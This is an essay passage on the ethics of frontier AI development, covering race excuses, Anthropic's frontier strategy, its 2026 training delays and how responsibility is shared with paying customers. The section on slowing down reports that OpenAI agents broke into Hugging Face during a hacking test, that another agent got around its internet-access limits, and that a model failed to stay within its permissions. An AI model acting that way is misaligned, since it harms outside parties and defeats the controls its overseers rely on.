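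Three months is a plausible gap. Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But today's gap may not predict the delay if A left the field. B could hire A's researchers, rent its chips and take over its customers, and might then need only one month to catch up. Or B might slow down without a rival to chase. If each new generation of models then took 15 months instead of 12, the delay would be three months after one generation and six after two.

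A developer's decision can also change what others decide. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, describes Glover's idea of *spirals*, in which one person's choice influences other people's. For example, if some supporters of a party that always loses decide that voting is pointless and stop, others may lose heart and stop too. In AI, each company that joins the race makes it easier for the next to say the race is happening anyway.

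A company may be right that someone else will build a new model if it stops, even if several companies could delay the model by stopping together. Suppose companies A and B are equally close to a new model and a third company is a year behind. If only A or only B stops, the date doesn't change, but if both stop, the model arrives a year later. Each company's excuse therefore depends on the other's decision to continue, so a company that uses it sincerely ought to welcome an agreement under which both would stop.

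Refusing to take part can also be worse than taking part, if whoever steps in would do more harm. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) mentions a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. A developer that expects its rivals to be reckless sees itself in Jim's position.

### Sales as a source of influence

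Anthropic's main defence of its own existence is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" (Claude's constitution, quoted in Lansing (2026), *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, calls this strategy a calculated bet. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that in 2023 the company already held that leading on safety required building advanced models. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of computing power, which customers and investors pay for.

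Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how a frontier company is supposed to influence the others. It can publish safety methods for them to copy and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices can also attract talented people, which puts pressure on competitors to match those practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

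There is some public evidence for this. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI soon said it would do the same, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a lead.

Critics reply that Anthropic adds to the race it wants to make safer. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of an Amodei essay from January 2026, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei commits to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He doesn't think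 the industry should regulate itself. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, Anthropic can't also claim that rivals would have built the same systems just as soon without it. It has to argue that its influence outweighs the acceleration. Suppose its presence brings advanced AI forward by four months, and each month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 0.4. If its influence on other companies lowers the chance by 0.3 points, Anthropic has made a catastrophe slightly more likely. If its influence lowers the chance by 0.5 points, it has made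 one slightly less likely. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that its influence is the larger one.

Anthropic's influence on the law is also open to dispute. Lansing points out that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker.

The defence doesn't justify every sale, either. Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic could give up some sales and keep some influence. It has about $264 billion in reserves after its share sale, so turning away a few customers would hardly reduce that influence. An extra subscription would also barely increase it if the money adds almost nothing to the company's research this year.

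### Slowing down while sales grew

In 2026 both of the leading developers slowed some of their work while demand was strong.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says the pause lasted two weeks and that it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI responded with a much wider pause, covering training and most other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

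OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns.

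According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed a model's *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training, by more than a month to protect the model from theft. In late November, days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that pre-training of the next frontier model would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may be the same delay that the prospectus described. Mathur reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

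Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, but the company still postponed its next model, which customers hadn't asked it to do. Demand makes it expensive for a developer to slow down, but evidently not impossible. Anthropic also limited its customers' influence, since more subscriptions couldn't shorten the delay.

How much these pauses slowed the frontier is a separate question. If the leading company delays its next model and its competitors carry on,

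delay to the frontier = the smaller of (the leader's delay, its lead over the next company).

If Anthropic led by two months, a six-week delay would hold back the frontier by six weeks. If it led by one month, the delay would hold back the frontier by only one month, and Anthropic would fall behind. If it was already behind, the delay wouldn't affect the frontier. The effect could also be smaller than these figures, because researchers can improve their methods while they wait and may train a better model when they start.

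OpenAI's pauses are good evidence of control but weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay. They followed incidents that had embarrassed the company and exposed it to legal trouble, so a purely selfish company might have paused too.

### Pausing alone

Anthropic promised more in 2023, when it pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures strong enough for them. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, published in May 2025, says the company had kept to this policy until then, but that nobody outside the company could enforce it and critics feared it would fail when it mattered most.

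In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The reasoning follows from the formula above. A company with no lead can't hold back the frontier by pausing alone, and it loses customers and influence if it tries. But the new condition gives every developer in a close race an excuse to continue, just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. A pause can do some good even without slowing the frontier, since a company that doesn't train a model it can't secure has one fewer dangerous model that could be stolen.

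Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to slow down. Its three steps were evaluators inside each company, limits on the pace of development agreed among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult without government support. Mowshowitz similarly takes the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless others do.

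According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also reports that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the share sale, while others thought it asked for far too little.

The November delay went further than the commitment in the September essay, because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else to act. Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Anthropic could also withstand a six-week delay, because it had just raised a record amount of money and customers kept paying for its existing models. It is unknown whether Anthropic would accept a delay that let a rival overtake it, and it warns investors about that outcome in its prospectus.

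### Does a paying customer take some of the blame?

Sharing responsibility with millions of customers does not necessarily make a developer's own part small. A developer who argues that it does is assuming that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so each person has less when more people are involved.

When several people cause a harm, their shares of responsibility can add up to more than 100%, so it is a mistake to divide a fixed total among them. In Parfit's example, two people each fire a shot that would have killed a man by itself, and the second shooter doesn't make the first only half responsible.

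If it had taken both bullets to kill the victim, it would be more plausible that each shooter was partly responsible, since neither did enough on his own. Frontier development is more like this case, because it needs both money and a decision to do the research. But the developer's responsibility still depends on what it did, not on how many others were involved. It would be making the same decision to train a new model whether it received $2.4 billion a year from 10 million subscribers or from one bank, and it would be strange if it became less responsible because more people had paid.

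If a court awards $100 million in compensation to people harmed by a model and the developer pays $90 million, only $10 million remains for anyone else to pay. Blame has no fixed total, though people may expect it to be divided in the same way.

The effects of a subscriber and a developer overlap, like those of the customer and the lender who made a data centre possible. The $9 a month that the light subscriber eventually adds to research counts in full for both the subscriber and Anthropic, because either could have prevented that spending.

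Anthropic and its customers differ much more in what they know. Anthropic sees its test results first. By November, according to Mathur, it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which a subscriber had no way of discovering. It has also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company admits that some abilities may come to light only after a model's release. But someone who knows that a product may be dangerous in unexpected ways has more reason to be careful with it than someone who doesn't.

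A subscriber controls only whether to pay, while the developer decides how much to spend on research, when to start training, which safeguards to require and whether to release the result. The developer also chooses whether to spend a customer's payment on research, and no customer forces that choice. Customers still bear some responsibility because they can predict roughly how their money will be used.

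A customer with more control has more responsibility, but this doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility. If a bank's contract makes a new data centre possible, the bank should think about what the developer will do there. The developer is still as responsible for what it trains there as if it had paid for the building from its own savings.

Because of their knowledge and control, developers also deserve more of the credit if frontier models turn out well, and bear more of the responsibility for any harm a delay causes. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If delaying a model by six weeks delays a cure, the people who chose the delay are responsible for that too.
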